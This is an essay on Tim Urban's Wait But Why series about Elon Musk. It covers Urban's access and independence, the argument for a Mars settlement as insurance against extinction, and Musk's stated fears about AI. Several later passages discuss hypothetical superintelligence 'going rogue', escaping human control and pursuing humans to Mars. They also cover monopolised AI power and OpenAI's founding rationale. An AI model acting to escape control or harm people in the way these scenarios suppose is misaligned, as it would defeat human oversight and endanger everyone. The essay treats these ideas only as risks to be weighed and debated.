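# Tim Urban's Elon Musk series and how it presented Musk's concerns about AI

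## How the series came about and what access Musk gave

Tim Urban's Elon Musk series consists of four long illustrated essays published on the blog Wait But Why between May and November 2015, and a fifth published in spring 2017. Urban wrote them after Musk phoned him and offered interviews and visits to the Tesla and SpaceX factories. He explained electric cars, rockets and brain implants to readers with no technical training, and described why Musk was building them. Many of Musk's reasons concerned human survival. Musk wanted a settlement on Mars as insurance against extinction, wanted many people to hold the power of AI instead of a few, and by 2017 wanted to join human brains to AI.

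Two terms recur throughout. An existential risk is a danger that could end the human species or permanently ruin its future. Examples include an asteroid that kills everyone and a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. A war that kills a tenth of humanity is a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors can rebuild. Superintelligence, which Urban calls ASI (artificial superintelligence), means an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every kind of thinking. A program that can only beat everyone at chess does not count. People who worry about superintelligence as an existential risk reason that humans control other animals by being cleverer, and could lose control to something cleverer still.

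### Urban, Musk and the AI posts

Urban wrote about these subjects openly as an amateur. *Tim, The Article* (Sinow, 2022) recounts that Urban earned a Harvard degree, tried composing for films, went into the tutoring business with a childhood friend, Andrew Finn, and in 2013 started the blog, which Urban writes and illustrates with stick figures. In a podcast interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator (2018), Urban put a curious layman at two or three on a ten-point scale of knowledge and a PhD at seven or eight. For each post, Urban aimed to reach five or six, then help readers get there in a shorter and funnier way.

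Urban used that method for a two-part post on AI in January 2015. He interviewed nobody, and read three books and perhaps 200 articles in about two weeks. What he read shocked him. In a passage that appears in Futurist Gerd's *Must-read piece by Tim Urban (WaitButWhy)* (2015), he called AI "by far THE most important topic for our future". Specialists had reservations about the details. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI risk, went through both parts passage by passage. For instance, Urban had written that the world advanced faster between 1985 and 2015 than in the thirty years before. Muehlhauser answered that this might be true of information technology but false of energy and transport, the fields Musk would soon ask Urban to write about.

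Musk was by then a celebrity. He was born in South Africa in 1971 and had made about $180 million after tax from the sale of PayPal. By Urban's figures, he put all of it into three companies: $100 million into the rocket company SpaceX, $70 million into the electric car maker Tesla and $10 million into the solar installer SolarCity. SpaceX and Tesla both nearly failed in 2008. By the spring of 2015, investors valued SpaceX at $12 billion and Tesla at just under $30 billion.

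Musk had also publicly warned that AI researchers were "summoning the demon", a remark Urban quoted in the AI posts. So the two agreed on AI before they spoke. According to OMR's *I am trying to find the 1 person in 1000* (2018), an article about a podcast interview with Urban, Musk retweeted both parts, and one of Musk's assistants then contacted Urban about a possible collaboration. Urban's lack of expertise was apparently an attraction. Urban told OMR that Musk "wanted someone to excite smart people about the topic".

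### The phone call, the factories and the lunch

Urban and Musk apparently first spoke by phone in April 2015, since Urban's opening post on Wait But Why, written in early May, mentions a surprise the month before. The call took place a few days after Urban first heard from Musk. Urban was in New York, and Musk explained what people misunderstood about cars, rockets and solar power. Musk suggested a longer talk in California if Urban wanted to write about these industries. Urban did, and already had Tesla and SpaceX on a list of future topics.

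On the phone, Musk made it clear that he wanted Urban to explain what was happening in the industries around his companies and why it mattered, not to provide advertising. He seemed bored by articles about himself, but Urban made the first post a profile of him anyway, predicting that it would annoy him.

After two weeks of cramming, Urban visited Tesla, where he toured the factory and the design studio. Sculptors there were shaving fractions of a millimetre off a full-size clay Model 3, a car that Tesla had not yet released. The next day he toured the SpaceX factory, where he could not take photographs because the government classes rocket technology as weapons technology. He interviewed several senior engineers and designers at both companies about their work, their industry and their boss. He also had a two-hour lunch with Musk, and they discussed subjects ranging from a carbon tax to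 voting on Mars. At the lunch, Musk named AI safety as one of the three things that most occupied his mind, alongside sustainable energy and life on other planets.

In Caravelis's (2017) interview, *Tim Urban*, Urban recalled being "a total mess" with Musk at first but quite at ease after a number of meetings. In Modern CTO's *Tim Urban, Co-Founder of WaitButWhy*, he later described Musk as "very available" and said he researched online first, asked Musk's staff to fill the gaps, and went to Musk only for the big picture. This saved Musk time, but it also meant that much of Urban's checking on technical matters went through Musk's employees.

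### What Urban published

Urban's index page on Wait But Why describes 2015 as a "six-month deep dive". Besides the main posts, it lists shorter ones on solar energy, the Hyperloop (Musk's idea for very fast ground transport) and SpaceX's Mars rocket. The dates of the first three essays below come from Urban's *The Elon Musk Post Series*.

| Post | Published | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk: The World's Raddest Man | 7 May 2015 | Musk's life, the factory visits and the lunch |
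| How Tesla Will Change the World | 2 June 2015 | Electric cars and sustainable energy |
| How (and Why) SpaceX Will Colonize Mars | 16 August 2015 | Space travel and the case for settling Mars |
| The Cook and the Chef: Musk's Secret Sauce | November 2015 | Urban's theory of how Musk thinks |
| Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future | Spring 2017 | Devices that pass signals between the brain and a computer |

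The usual figures for the series' size and readership, 95,000 words across the four posts of 2015 and more than 4.5 million readers, come from World Science Festival's speaker biography, *Tim Urban*. Speakers tend to supply such biographies themselves, so the readership figure is probably Urban's own count. The word count is easier to believe, since Paradox of the Day's *Why Tesla will not change the world*, a hostile 17,000-word commentary, puts the Tesla post alone at about 25,000 words. The Neuralink post added another 38,000 words and took about 400 hours, by Urban's estimate to Caravelis.

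### Payment, drafts and independence

Urban has been open about the terms when asked, most fully in a conversation with the critic Virginia Heffernan that Heleo published after the Neuralink post. Heffernan raised the standard worry about access journalism, in which reporters get exclusive material by staying close to a source but still owe their first duty to readers and must be free to criticise. She then asked whether Urban had taken money from Musk.

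Urban had not, and said Musk had never offered any. There was no contract or non-disclosure agreement. The understanding was that Urban could ask anyone anything and would let Musk's side read the post before publication, only to catch errors and proprietary information the company did not want released. Nobody had ever asked Urban to soften a criticism or make something look better. Urban said the agreement had "always been" like this, which would cover both 2015 and 2017.

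Musk's people read drafts of the posts but, by Urban's account, had no right to approve them. Many newspapers forbid showing drafts to sources at all. The check for errors probably helped readers, since the posts were full of engineering and Urban was self-taught. The check for secrets is more questionable, because the company decides what counts as a secret. The first post describes the call, the tours and the lunch in comic detail but doesn't mention that the companies would see drafts. The terms were not put in writing, so the evidence for them is Urban's word, which no one appears to have contradicted.

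Urban told Heffernan that he would probably never have written a really critical post about Neuralink, because writing about an unimpressive company is no fun. He said the companies looked good in the posts because they were "awesome". He also pointed to moments of criticism in the Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink posts, and said that Musk's side had not "uttered a peep" about them.

That reply addresses censorship but not how Musk and Urban chose each other. Musk picked a writer who already shared his view of AI, and Urban takes on only companies he admires. The Missing Slate (2016) noticed the fit, calling optimism the blog's "secret sauce" and Musk's fondness for it logical. A writer and subject matched in this way can be honest with each other and still produce a favourable account without anyone asking for changes.

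Urban also stood to gain in ways other than pay. Reader donations helped support the blog, and Musk attracted readers. At the top of the fourth post, as quoted on Pearltrees, Urban thanked donors for making the blog sustainable. He could also gain further access to Musk's companies. Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, later wrote to him about Neuralink and offered "all the access you had before". Teller might not have sent that message to a writer who had harshly criticized Tesla in 2015, but it doesn't follow that Urban held anything back to earn it.

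### The tone of the posts

Urban wrote the first post as an open admirer of Musk. He compared the invitation to a call from Zeus offering to answer questions about lightning, and wrote that Musk was "already doing more for humanity than literally anyone on the planet". At lunch, Urban urged Musk to take up human genetic engineering as well. Musk was more cautious, and brought up Hitler's dream of genetic purity as a problem he did not know how to avoid. Urban later joked that he had brushed the ethics aside with no idea what he was talking about.

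Urban also included unflattering material. He quoted an anonymous SpaceX engineer who described people leaving meetings with Musk "defeated", and a Musk employee who admitted to "lots of sleepless nights". He used the word "tyrant". But he attributed both the worship and the misery to employees' respect for Musk, and gave Musk credit for working 100 hours a week when he demanded 80 from his staff. That explanation may well be right for the people Urban met, but they were senior staff still at the companies, talking to Musk's guest. The one former employee he quoted, from a thread on the question-and-answer site Quora, was largely an admirer, and nobody who had left in anger appears in the post.

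Urban's chief outside source was an advance copy of Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk, due out on 19 May 2015, which he recommended to anyone who wanted the full story. The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, writing years later, took a darker view of Musk from the same book and wondered how such a capable man could pick needless fights with regulators, file lawsuits he couldn't win and abuse employees he couldn't spare. That reviewer also knew about Musk's later conduct, so the contrast is not entirely fair to Urban. In *The Elon Musk Blog Series*, a reader who compared the biography with the blog preferred the blog, and praised and recommended it as "what Musk would want you to read".

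The first essay's title was changed after publication. A forum post by walker450 (2015) preserves the original web address, which contained the words "the worlds raddest man". The present address does not. The opening now calls Musk "the an exceptionally rad man", and the stray "the" looks like a remnant of a hasty edit. Further down, Urban still gives the old title in full. The change probably came after November 2017, when tim.blog, the site of the podcaster Tim Ferriss, still listed the essay under that title. The page has no note explaining when or why the title was changed.

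### Reception, and Urban on Musk since

David Roberts, who covered energy for Vox, called the series "the meatiest, most fascinating, most satisfying posts I've read in ages", a line that Ferriss's site quotes. In an essay excerpted by Tools & Toys, Roberts complained that the cleverest people in the technology world neglect politics, even though Musk's own companies could not succeed without public policy.

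Critics of the series mostly objected to its reasoning. In *Link*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong about the fourth essay, a member objected that Urban had ignored survivorship bias, the error of judging a method by the people who succeeded with it while overlooking those who failed. Musk's habits of thought might have worked for him but might make someone else an outcast. Urban's access is relevant to this objection because a writer who spends months with one successful person and his employees does not meet the people who failed.

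The harshest attack on the relationship came in spring 2022, when Musk was buying Twitter. In *Wait but Why Is Tim Urban Back?*, written for the gossip site Gawker, Timms called Urban one of Silicon Valley's "most useful idiots". Timms argued that Musk's attention raised Urban's profile, and that Urban assured Musk and other founders that they were on a noble quest and not simply after profit. Timms was angry mainly about Urban's politics and identified no error in the 2015 essays. Sinow, who loves the blog, found the Gawker piece mean and badly argued, but also thought Urban was "too positive about Elon Musk" and poor at acknowledging what made Musk controversial.

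Urban's own view of Musk changed little in those years. In 2017 he told Caravelis that Mark Zuckerberg might end up as impactful as Musk, meaning this as high praise for Zuckerberg. In the Y Combinator interview he was proud that an MIT student had chosen to work at SpaceX because of his posts. While finishing a book that came out in 2023, he told Modern CTO that he believed in the companies' mission and wanted to help them find recruits and supporters. This went beyond Musk's original request, which was for explanation without advertising. During the Twitter purchase, in a tweet that Timms quotes, Urban cited the many hours he and Musk had spent talking and wrote, "I wholeheartedly believe his heart is in the right place in his endeavors."

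All of those remarks predate Musk's time in government. In 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting office. Barrow (2025) reports in *Elon Musk admits DOGE was only ‘somewhat successful’* that Musk afterwards judged it only partly a success and wished he had worked on his companies instead. By February 2026, according to KQED, Musk had merged SpaceX with his own AI company, xAI, and was worth more than $800 billion. Urban had put his net worth at $12.9 billion in the first post.

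## The argument for settling Mars as insurance against extinction

Musk's main stated reason for building rockets is that a self-sustaining settlement on another planet would let humanity survive the loss of Earth. Urban set out this argument in Part 2 of *How (and Why) SpaceX Will Colonize Mars*, published on Wait But Why in August 2015. When he told friends that Musk wanted to put a million people on Mars, some laughed, some decided that Musk was a silly billionaire, and nobody said it made sense. So Urban built the case slowly, starting with asteroids and exploding stars before turning to the dangers that humans create, including AI.

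### Natural disasters and the second copy

Animals have existed for about 600 million years and have gone through five mass extinctions, the worst of which wiped out about 95% of species. Urban thought there was a good chance of another in the next 50 million years. A thousand years is one 50,000th of that, so he put the chance of a mass extinction in the next thousand years at about 1 in 50,000. He compared the danger to standing on a spot that lightning will probably strike sometime this month. Humanity's next thousand years on Earth are about as dangerous as one minute on that spot, and a single lifetime is about as dangerous as five seconds there.

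This is twice what Urban's own numbers imply. Later in the post, he gave an average of one mass extinction every 100 million years, or a 1 in 100,000 chance per thousand years. He seems to have treated "a good chance" as near certainty, but if mass extinctions occur randomly at that average rate, the chance of at least one in 50 million years is only about 39%. Some humans might also survive a mass extinction, so the risk of human extinction from this source is even lower.

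Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who defended Musk's reasoning in Practical Ethics' *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, estimated natural extinction risk from how long species usually last. The average mammal species lasts about a million years, and humans are more numerous, widespread and adaptable than most. Sandberg concluded that the natural risk is probably not much above one in a million per year. This puts the ceiling at roughly 1 in 1,000 per thousand years, which is fifty times Urban's figure, partly because species die out in many ways besides mass extinctions. Even at that ceiling, the risk over a century is only 1 in 10,000.

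Urban therefore based his case for Mars on the very long run. He compared Earth to a computer's hard drive and each species to an Excel document stored on it. If 50 million years are scaled down to one month, the drive has crashed five times in the past year, erasing most of the documents each time. Anyone who kept an extremely important document on such a drive would copy it to a second one. Mars would be no more reliable than Earth, but the two would usually crash at different times, so the survivors on one planet could make a new copy.

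A Mars settlement would insure humanity against extinction only if it were self-sustaining, which Urban defined as able to survive and grow if Earth vanished. Its people would have to dig their own mines, build their own hospitals, launch their own satellites and get through food shortages and wars without help. Musk doubted that 10,000 or even 100,000 people could do all of that, and thought a million should be enough. Urban called this a rough estimate and did not explain how Musk reached it.

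A settlement on Mars would give no protection against a disaster that struck both planets, and Urban's own list of natural threats includes several candidates. The settlement would be safe from an asteroid that hit Earth, and probably from an epidemic. But a supernova within 30 light years, or a gamma-ray burst (a beam of radiation from a collapsing star) pointed toward the solar system, would hit both planets, and a giant solar flare might too. Urban's answer was to keep expanding, first to other moons and asteroids and eventually to other stars.

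### Why Urban thought it was urgent

Urban admitted that none of this is a reason to hurry. He wrote that if humanity took a few thousand years to work out how to leave Earth, it would probably manage before anything too catastrophic happened. So this argument alone doesn't justify founding SpaceX in 2002.

Urban thought humanity's growing power could cause its extinction. He argued that technology speeds up the development of more technology, so progress accelerates until a species can change life on its planet as much in a century as evolution once did in hundreds of millions of years. He called this the "God Point" and thought humanity had reached it or was very close. At that stage, a species can make itself almost impossible to kill off, for instance by spreading to other planets, or it can destroy itself by accident. Its future depends on which happens first. Urban's examples of self-destruction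 were an engineered plague, a particle collider catastrophe, a chain reaction of tiny robots, runaway climate change and "an accidentally-unfriendly artificial superintelligence".

So the urgency depends entirely on dangers that humans create. Urban calculated that the natural risk is negligible but gave no estimate of the human-made risk, which is understandable because nobody has one. Sandberg said only that the yearly chance of such threats is far above one in a million. He had good reasons, though, since humans invent new dangers much faster than nature does and sometimes design them to do as much harm as possible.

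Musk also argued from the Fermi paradox, which Urban wrote worried him most. The paradox is that no sign of alien life has turned up, although the universe seems to offer many places for it. Musk suspected that there were "lots of one-planet dead civilizations." If intelligent life arises often and none of it has spread far enough for humans to notice, then something usually stops it, and a species still on its first planet may not have met that obstacle yet.

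This is suggestive at best, because the silence fits just as well with intelligent life almost never arising, in which case there are no dead civilizations to learn from. Musk addressed that possibility by saying that if humans are very rare, "we'd better get to the multi-planet situation fast". Rarity would make extinction a greater loss, but it is not evidence that the danger is high. The paradox also fits poorly with a fear of AI in particular. A superintelligence that destroyed its makers and then spread through space would itself be a sign of alien intelligence, and astronomers have seen no such sign.

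### Whether Mars would protect anyone from AI

Mars seems to offer less protection against superintelligence than against the other four human-made dangers Urban lists. A few months in a spacecraft would act as a quarantine against a plague, which has no aims. But a superintelligence with the goal of eliminating humans would have a reason to look for the survivors, and if SpaceX's engineers could reach Mars, something much more intelligent presumably could too. It might not need a rocket, because software can be sent by radio in minutes and settlers in sealed habitats would rely on computers to keep them alive.

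Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, put this objection to Musk in person. Maureen Dowd gave the best-known account in a 2017 Vanity Fair article, which Fortune (2017) recommended to its readers and the executive Bill Taylor quoted at length. In the canteen of the SpaceX factory, Musk told Hassabis he was working on the most important project in the world, settling other planets. Hassabis replied that superintelligence was the most important project. Musk said this was one reason to settle Mars, as a "bolt-hole" if AI turned on humanity. Hassabis, amused, said AI would simply follow humans there.

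Other accounts differ on who brought up AI. In Isaacson (2023), a Time article that also appears as Readly's *The control key* (2023), Musk names world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilization as his reasons for going to Mars, and Hassabis tells him to add AI to the list. In the New York Times version, as Gizmodo summarises it, Hassabis said the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow, and Musk, who had not thought of this, was speechless. The accounts agree that Hassabis connected AI to the Mars plan during a visit to SpaceX, and two of the three include the point about AI following. The visit came soon after the men met in 2012, so Musk had probably heard the objection well before he spoke to Urban. Urban's post nevertheless uses superintelligence as a reason to hurry to Mars without addressing the objection that AI could follow.

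Dowd added that Musk could think of scenarios in which AI would not follow people to Mars, but the passage doesn't describe any. Possible examples include a terrorist using AI to design a plague, or automated weapons starting a war that stayed on Earth. Settling Mars would help somewhat in such cases, where AI makes an ordinary disaster more likely, but it would do little against a superintelligence with its own goals, which was what had frightened Urban in his AI posts. Sandberg accepted that a malevolent AI was unlikely to leave one world alone, and argued only that people spread over several worlds would have more time to respond.

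Urban acknowledged that some disasters "could wipe out the species even if it's on multiple planets", but argued that humanity would be much easier to wipe out if everyone lived on one. He didn't say which disasters he meant or how much of the total danger they made up, though the value of settling Mars as insurance depends on that.

An example with invented numbers shows how much common-cause disasters reduce the protection a second planet offers. Suppose that Earth and a self-sustaining Mars each face a 10% risk of destruction over some period. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both planets is 10% of 10%, or 1%, so the second planet cuts the risk of extinction tenfold. Now suppose that half of each planet's risk comes from common-cause disasters. A single disaster then has a 5% chance of destroying both. In the other 95% of cases, each planet still has about a 5.3% chance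 of being destroyed separately, and both are destroyed roughly 0.3% of the time. The total risk is about 5.3%, so the second planet cuts it by slightly less than half. If nine tenths of the risk is common-cause, the total is about 9%, and settling Mars barely reduces the risk.

Sandberg wrote that a second world would at least halve the total risk. In this illustration, that is true only if common-cause disasters make up slightly less than half of the total risk. Someone who worries mainly about asteroids and plagues can accept that assumption, but someone who thinks superintelligence is the greatest danger, as Urban did after his AI posts, probably can't.

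### Cheaper refuges, dependence on Earth and new dangers

Critics have doubted that settling Mars is the sensible precaution even against disasters that would spare the planet. The philosopher Ian Stoner, who thinks humans should leave Mars alone for the sake of science, argued that a settlement would insure against only a narrow range of threats. Urban had quoted the science fiction writer Larry Niven's joke that the dinosaurs died out because they had no space programme. Stoner answered that the asteroid "killed them because they lacked blankets". Humans have blankets, and could also invest in seed banks and in finding and deflecting asteroids.

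A commenter on Sandberg's post made the same point more bluntly, saying that Earth would still be a paradise next to Mars after a nuclear war and a pandemic. Urban himself had written that even the harshest spot on Earth is far easier to live in than anywhere on Mars. People who could keep a million settlers alive on Mars could surely keep a million alive in shelters on a ruined Earth for much less money.

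Gottlieb (2019), in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, replied to Stoner that the fair comparison for a Mars settlement is a huge series of bunkers holding supplies for thousands of years, which makes the choice harder. Asteroid detection protects only against asteroids, while distance from Earth protects against many threats, including pandemics. Gottlieb also suggested that Mars might be a useful stop on the way to somewhere better, since its ice could be turned into rocket fuel. But Gottlieb set out to show that settling Mars is permissible, a weaker claim than Musk's.

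Sandberg conceded more, writing that refuges on Earth would cost little by comparison and that it was "somewhat unclear" whether space was the best use of the money. He saw two advantages in Mars. It is naturally isolated, and a refuge there might help against dangers nobody has thought of yet, whereas most precautions deal with one known threat. He added that the sealed habitats needed for Mars would make great refuges on Earth, which seems true but is also a reason to build them on Earth first.

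A harder problem is that a Mars settlement would depend on Earth. Another reader pointed out that nobody has managed to build a self-supporting colony even in Antarctica, where there is air to breathe. Until a settlement could make its own medicines, computer chips and spare parts, the loss of Earth would kill it too, only more slowly. In the illustration above, such a settlement would leave the risk of losing everyone at about 10%. Musk's figure of a million people reflects this problem, but it also means that the settlement would offer no protection until the project was nearly complete. Sandberg defended Musk by saying that he was trying to turn an impossible task into a possible one, and that the effort was still at an early stage.

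Settlement might also create new dangers. Stoner argued that humans would carry war and environmental destruction with them to Mars. Gottlieb answered that a war could break out there, but a nuclear war on Earth need not spread to Mars. This is surely right as long as the two planets are not fighting each other. If they are, their technology is worrying, because a civilization with regular traffic between planets would be good at nudging asteroids onto new orbits. Sandberg includes methods for doing this in his list of dangers that did not exist a century ago.

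One of Sandberg's readers thought the main danger was humanity's failure to cooperate, which leaving Earth would not cure. Sandberg agreed, but said that a pandemic vaccine wouldn't cure it either, and thought the objection held only if spending the money on cooperation would clearly do more good. The reader insisted that it would, and added that believing in a lifeboat would make people compete for places, which would make extinction more likely. Sandberg had partly answered this in the post itself, doubting that Mars would attract the elite, since life there would be dangerous and isolated. Early settlers would take on more risk than the people who stayed on Earth.

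### SpaceX's Mars plans in late 2026

The timetable has slipped by about a decade. In 2016, when Musk presented the rocket now called Starship, he planned to send cargo to Mars in 2022 and a crew in 2024 (Quillette, 2025). In December 2026, Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026) reported that Musk hoped to land a Starship on Mars in five or six years, without a crew for safety reasons. Starship made its twelfth test flight in May and has since reached orbit, but according to Jones's *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (2026), SpaceX must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars.

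In February 2026 Musk said that SpaceX would first concentrate on building a city on the Moon, which might take less than ten years, compared with more than twenty for Mars. This plan keeps the multiplanetary rationale. Sandberg thought a Moon habitat would have nearly the same advantages as one on Mars, though Urban and Gottlieb both considered the Moon a worse place to live, and it is only days away from any disaster on Earth. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal with Musk, has claimed that Musk lost hope of reaching Mars in his lifetime, and that a conversation with Hassabis finally convinced him. The source for this is World of Weird Things' *musk's fear of “woke a.i.” might have killed his martian dreams* (2025), a mocking blog post about a podcast, and Musk's statements since then don't fit the claim well.

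SpaceX still uses the argument that Urban explained. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June before it sold shares to the public, the company promised "species-level redundancy" and added, "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs." It has also kept the figure of a million people. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026) reports that Musk will receive all of a billion-share award only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent Mars colony of at least that many people.

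SpaceX has been more careful about when this might happen, and gave investors no date for a Mars settlement (Fortune, 2026). *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (Wang, 2026) reported the company's warning that settlements on the Moon and Mars depend on unproven technologies. Most experts think a million-person settlement is at least decades away (Malay Mail, 2026).

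AI's role in the argument has since changed. Urban listed superintelligence among the reasons to leave Earth quickly. SpaceX, now merged with xAI, also told investors that AI makes its mission more urgent, but mainly because AI could speed up space exploration and needs more electricity than Earth can easily provide. It wants a Moon base partly to support a vast expansion of AI computing. Its capital spending in 2025, including xAI's for the full year, was $12.7 billion on AI and $3.8 billion on space. Tesla's humanoid robots may be among the first cargo to Mars, so AI would probably reach the refuge before people did.

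## What Musk told Urban about the danger of AI

Urban's four 2015 posts on Wait But Why contain very little about AI. The main passage is a four-sentence note in the opening profile, where Urban wrote that Musk was "very, very concerned" about it. Urban knew of Musk's 2014 remark about "summoning the demon", but hadn't realised how much Musk thought about AI until they had lunch and Musk named it as one of his three main concerns.

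Urban also writes that Musk, as a student, asked himself what would most affect the future of humanity and arrived at the internet, sustainable energy, space exploration, AI and rewriting the human genetic code. Musk was unsure whether the last two would turn out well. Urban repeats the list in the series' closing essay, *The Cook and the Chef*, but leaves out these doubts.

Wait But Why's *How Tesla Will Change The World* is mainly a history of energy and cars. In the SpaceX post, Urban brings up AI in his own voice as one reason to settle Mars soon. He also describes it as a possible turning point in the history of life, comparable to the move from the oceans onto land. These passages make up a few hundred of the series' roughly 95,000 words.

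This is probably because Urban organised the series around Musk's companies, none of which was yet devoted to AI, and because he had just published two long posts on the subject. Musk was still talking about AI in October 2015, a month before the last post in the series, when he gave his predictions for AI, renewable energy and space at Stanford, in a conversation recorded as Stanford eCorner's *Elon Musk’s Vision for the Future [Entire Talk]* (2015).

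### Musk's fear as evidence

Urban did not give Musk's reasons for being afraid in his note. He wrote that Musk was very smart, knew "a ton about AI" and was sincerely concerned, and that this "makes me scared". He treated the Fermi paradox similarly, adding that Musk's fear made him feel "not great".

Musk's concern was some evidence that AI was dangerous. Urban had reason to think Musk was sincere, because one employee told him that when asked in private what he really thought after a press conference or negotiation, Musk would reply, "I think exactly what I said." Musk had also invested in an AI research company called Vicarious, and investors sometimes see work that the public does not. But Musk could be sincere and still be wrong, and success with rockets and cars does not make anyone an expert on AI. Urban was not the only writer to treat Musk's concern as evidence. The Christian Science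 Monitor's August 2014 article *Elon Musk* argued that such warnings "carry weight" when they come from such a prominent inventor.

Musk's opinion was also less independent of Urban's than it may have looked. The article was about a tweet in which Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Urban had drawn on Bostrom for his own AI posts, so his agreement with Musk is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion separately.

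In a second tweet, Musk hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but added that it was increasingly likely that they were. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has nothing left to do. Musk feared that humanity would prove to be only a brief step toward something else. He also told Urban, when explaining why he had not become a physicist, that he wanted to make sure "knowledge in a human context" would still be possible in the future. He did not want a future in which a superintelligence went on making discoveries after humans were gone.

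In *The Cook and the Chef*, the closing essay of the series, Urban defined dogma as believing something because an authority says it is true, and praised Musk for reasoning up from basic facts instead. By that standard, Urban's note on AI was wrong to treat Musk's fear as a reason to be afraid. Urban had set out the arguments at length in January, though, and in the note he was describing a feeling more than trying to prove anything. He also admitted in the closing essay that he had been drinking "the Elon Musk Kool-Aid" throughout the series.

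### Stronger computers or incomprehensible minds

Musk and Urban disagreed at lunch about what a greater intelligence would be like. Urban thought consciousness rose smoothly with intelligence, so that an ape is more conscious than a chicken and a human more conscious than an ape. A much smarter alien would be to humans as humans are to apes or ants. Musk thought human consciousness was more like a switch that had flipped on at some point in evolution, and that no other animal had it. He also saw humans as weak computers, and thought anything smarter would be a stronger computer rather than something beyond human imagination.

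Whether a machine is conscious matters less for safety, because a machine that experiences nothing could still pursue a goal that gets people killed. Urban had warned in his AI posts against imagining a machine that turns evil. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, thanked Urban for the warning because he was tired of correcting that confusion, even among AI scientists.

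Whether humans could understand a superintelligence matters much more. If Urban was right, people could no more check its plans than ants can check the plans for a road, so they would have to get its goals right before switching it on. If Musk was right, people might be able to follow its reasoning, at least slowly and with help, and catch some of its mistakes. Musk's view also makes it easier to imagine joining a human brain to an AI, as he later proposed.

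Still, Musk's view is not very reassuring, since a Go champion who knows the rules and can study every move afterwards still loses to a stronger program. Musk also seems to have moved towards Urban's picture. In 2017 he said that humans who failed to merge with AI might end up like house cats, and added, "A house cat's a good outcome, by the way." This comparison is closer to Urban's picture because cats do not think of their owners as stronger cats and have very little idea of what their owners are doing.

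### "We shouldn't build it"

Musk's bluntest remarks from 2015 appear in Wait But Why's 2017 post *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. Urban recalled asking him whether he would ever join the effort to build superintelligence. Musk answered, "My honest opinion is that we shouldn't build it." Urban then said that building something smarter than yourself seemed like a basic Darwinian error, a phrase he had taken from Bostrom. Musk replied, "We're gonna win the Darwin Award, collectively," referring to a joke prize for people who remove themselves from the gene pool through their own stupidity.

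Neither the opening profile nor *The Cook and the Chef* includes these remarks, though both remarks would have told readers more than the note about how smart Musk was. They show that he objected to building superintelligence at all, not just to building it carelessly.

In December 2015, a month after the series ended, Musk, the investor Sam Altman and several others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory. It aimed to find a safe path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. Musk told Urban in 2017 that he had been trying to sound the alarm about AI for quite a while, but "it was clearly having no impact", so he would have to help develop AI "in a way that's good".

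That was a rather quick judgment of the warnings. Musk had discussed the danger in private earlier, but only about 16 months passed between his tweets about Bostrom's book and the launch of OpenAI. Few campaigns against a profitable technology succeed that quickly. Still, by 2017 nobody had stopped or even slowed the research.

Urban explained this by comparing humanity to a single giant organism, which he called the Human Colossus. It wants to create value, so it keeps inventing things whether or not they are safe. In Urban's account, pleading with it is useless and government threats achieve little, so Musk trains it like a dog, with treats. For example, Tesla made an electric car that people would want, and other manufacturers followed.

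OpenAI does not fit this pattern well. Electric cars were a substitute for what Musk wanted people to give up, but OpenAI set out to build the same kind of technology as everyone else, only more responsibly, rather than a substitute for superintelligence. That can be reasonable if the technology is coming anyway and careful people can influence how it arrives. But it can also bring the danger closer, and every other laboratory can justify its work the same way.

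In 2017, Musk gave Urban more of his reasoning than Urban had published in 2015. He pointed to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, which had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one and a year later was beating the best players every time. Go allows far more possibilities than chess, and online battle games such as Dota 2 allow far more than Go. Musk said that AI could not yet win at the online games but would, and that reality was the last and largest game of this kind. He was right about Dota 2, where an OpenAI system beat the world champions in 2019.

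Learning is harder in the real world than in games. A program can play a game millions of times and always find out who won, but Muehlhauser pointed out that learning in the real world sometimes requires waiting for a slow natural process to finish. That is a reason to expect slower progress outside games, but not to expect progress to stop at the human level.

### Monopoly and loss of control

Musk told Urban that "something bad" might happen once AI surpassed human intelligence, and gave two examples. A small group of people could monopolize its power, or the AI could "go rogue". The owners are the problem in the first case, because the AI does what they want, but it hardly matters who owns a rogue AI, because it does something that nobody wants.

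Urban thought loss of control was probably the worse danger and wrote that it kept Musk up at night. Musk had emphasized misuse a few months earlier, when Altman (2016), in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, asked him what a good future with AI would look like. He was more concerned that someone would use AI badly, or that a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency would steal it from people who meant well, than that it would develop a will of its own "right off the bat". The two accounts are compatible if Musk expected misuse first and loss of control later. But Altman ran OpenAI with him, and misuse was the danger OpenAI seemed best suited to address.

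Musk's remedy was what he called the "democratization" of AI, so that no single company or small group would control the most advanced systems. He described this as the best available alternative rather than something he was advocating.

Urban explained OpenAI's plan by comparing AI to a magic wand that gives its owner power over everyone else, including the power to stop them from making wands. Normally, a few pioneers would work on such a thing in secret, and the first to succeed would hold all the power. OpenAI would instead publish each discovery so that millions of people could use it. By the time somebody finished the first wand, thousands of others would be close behind, with wands made for different purposes. Musk made the point by saying that there is no problem if everyone comes from Superman's home planet, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a disaster.

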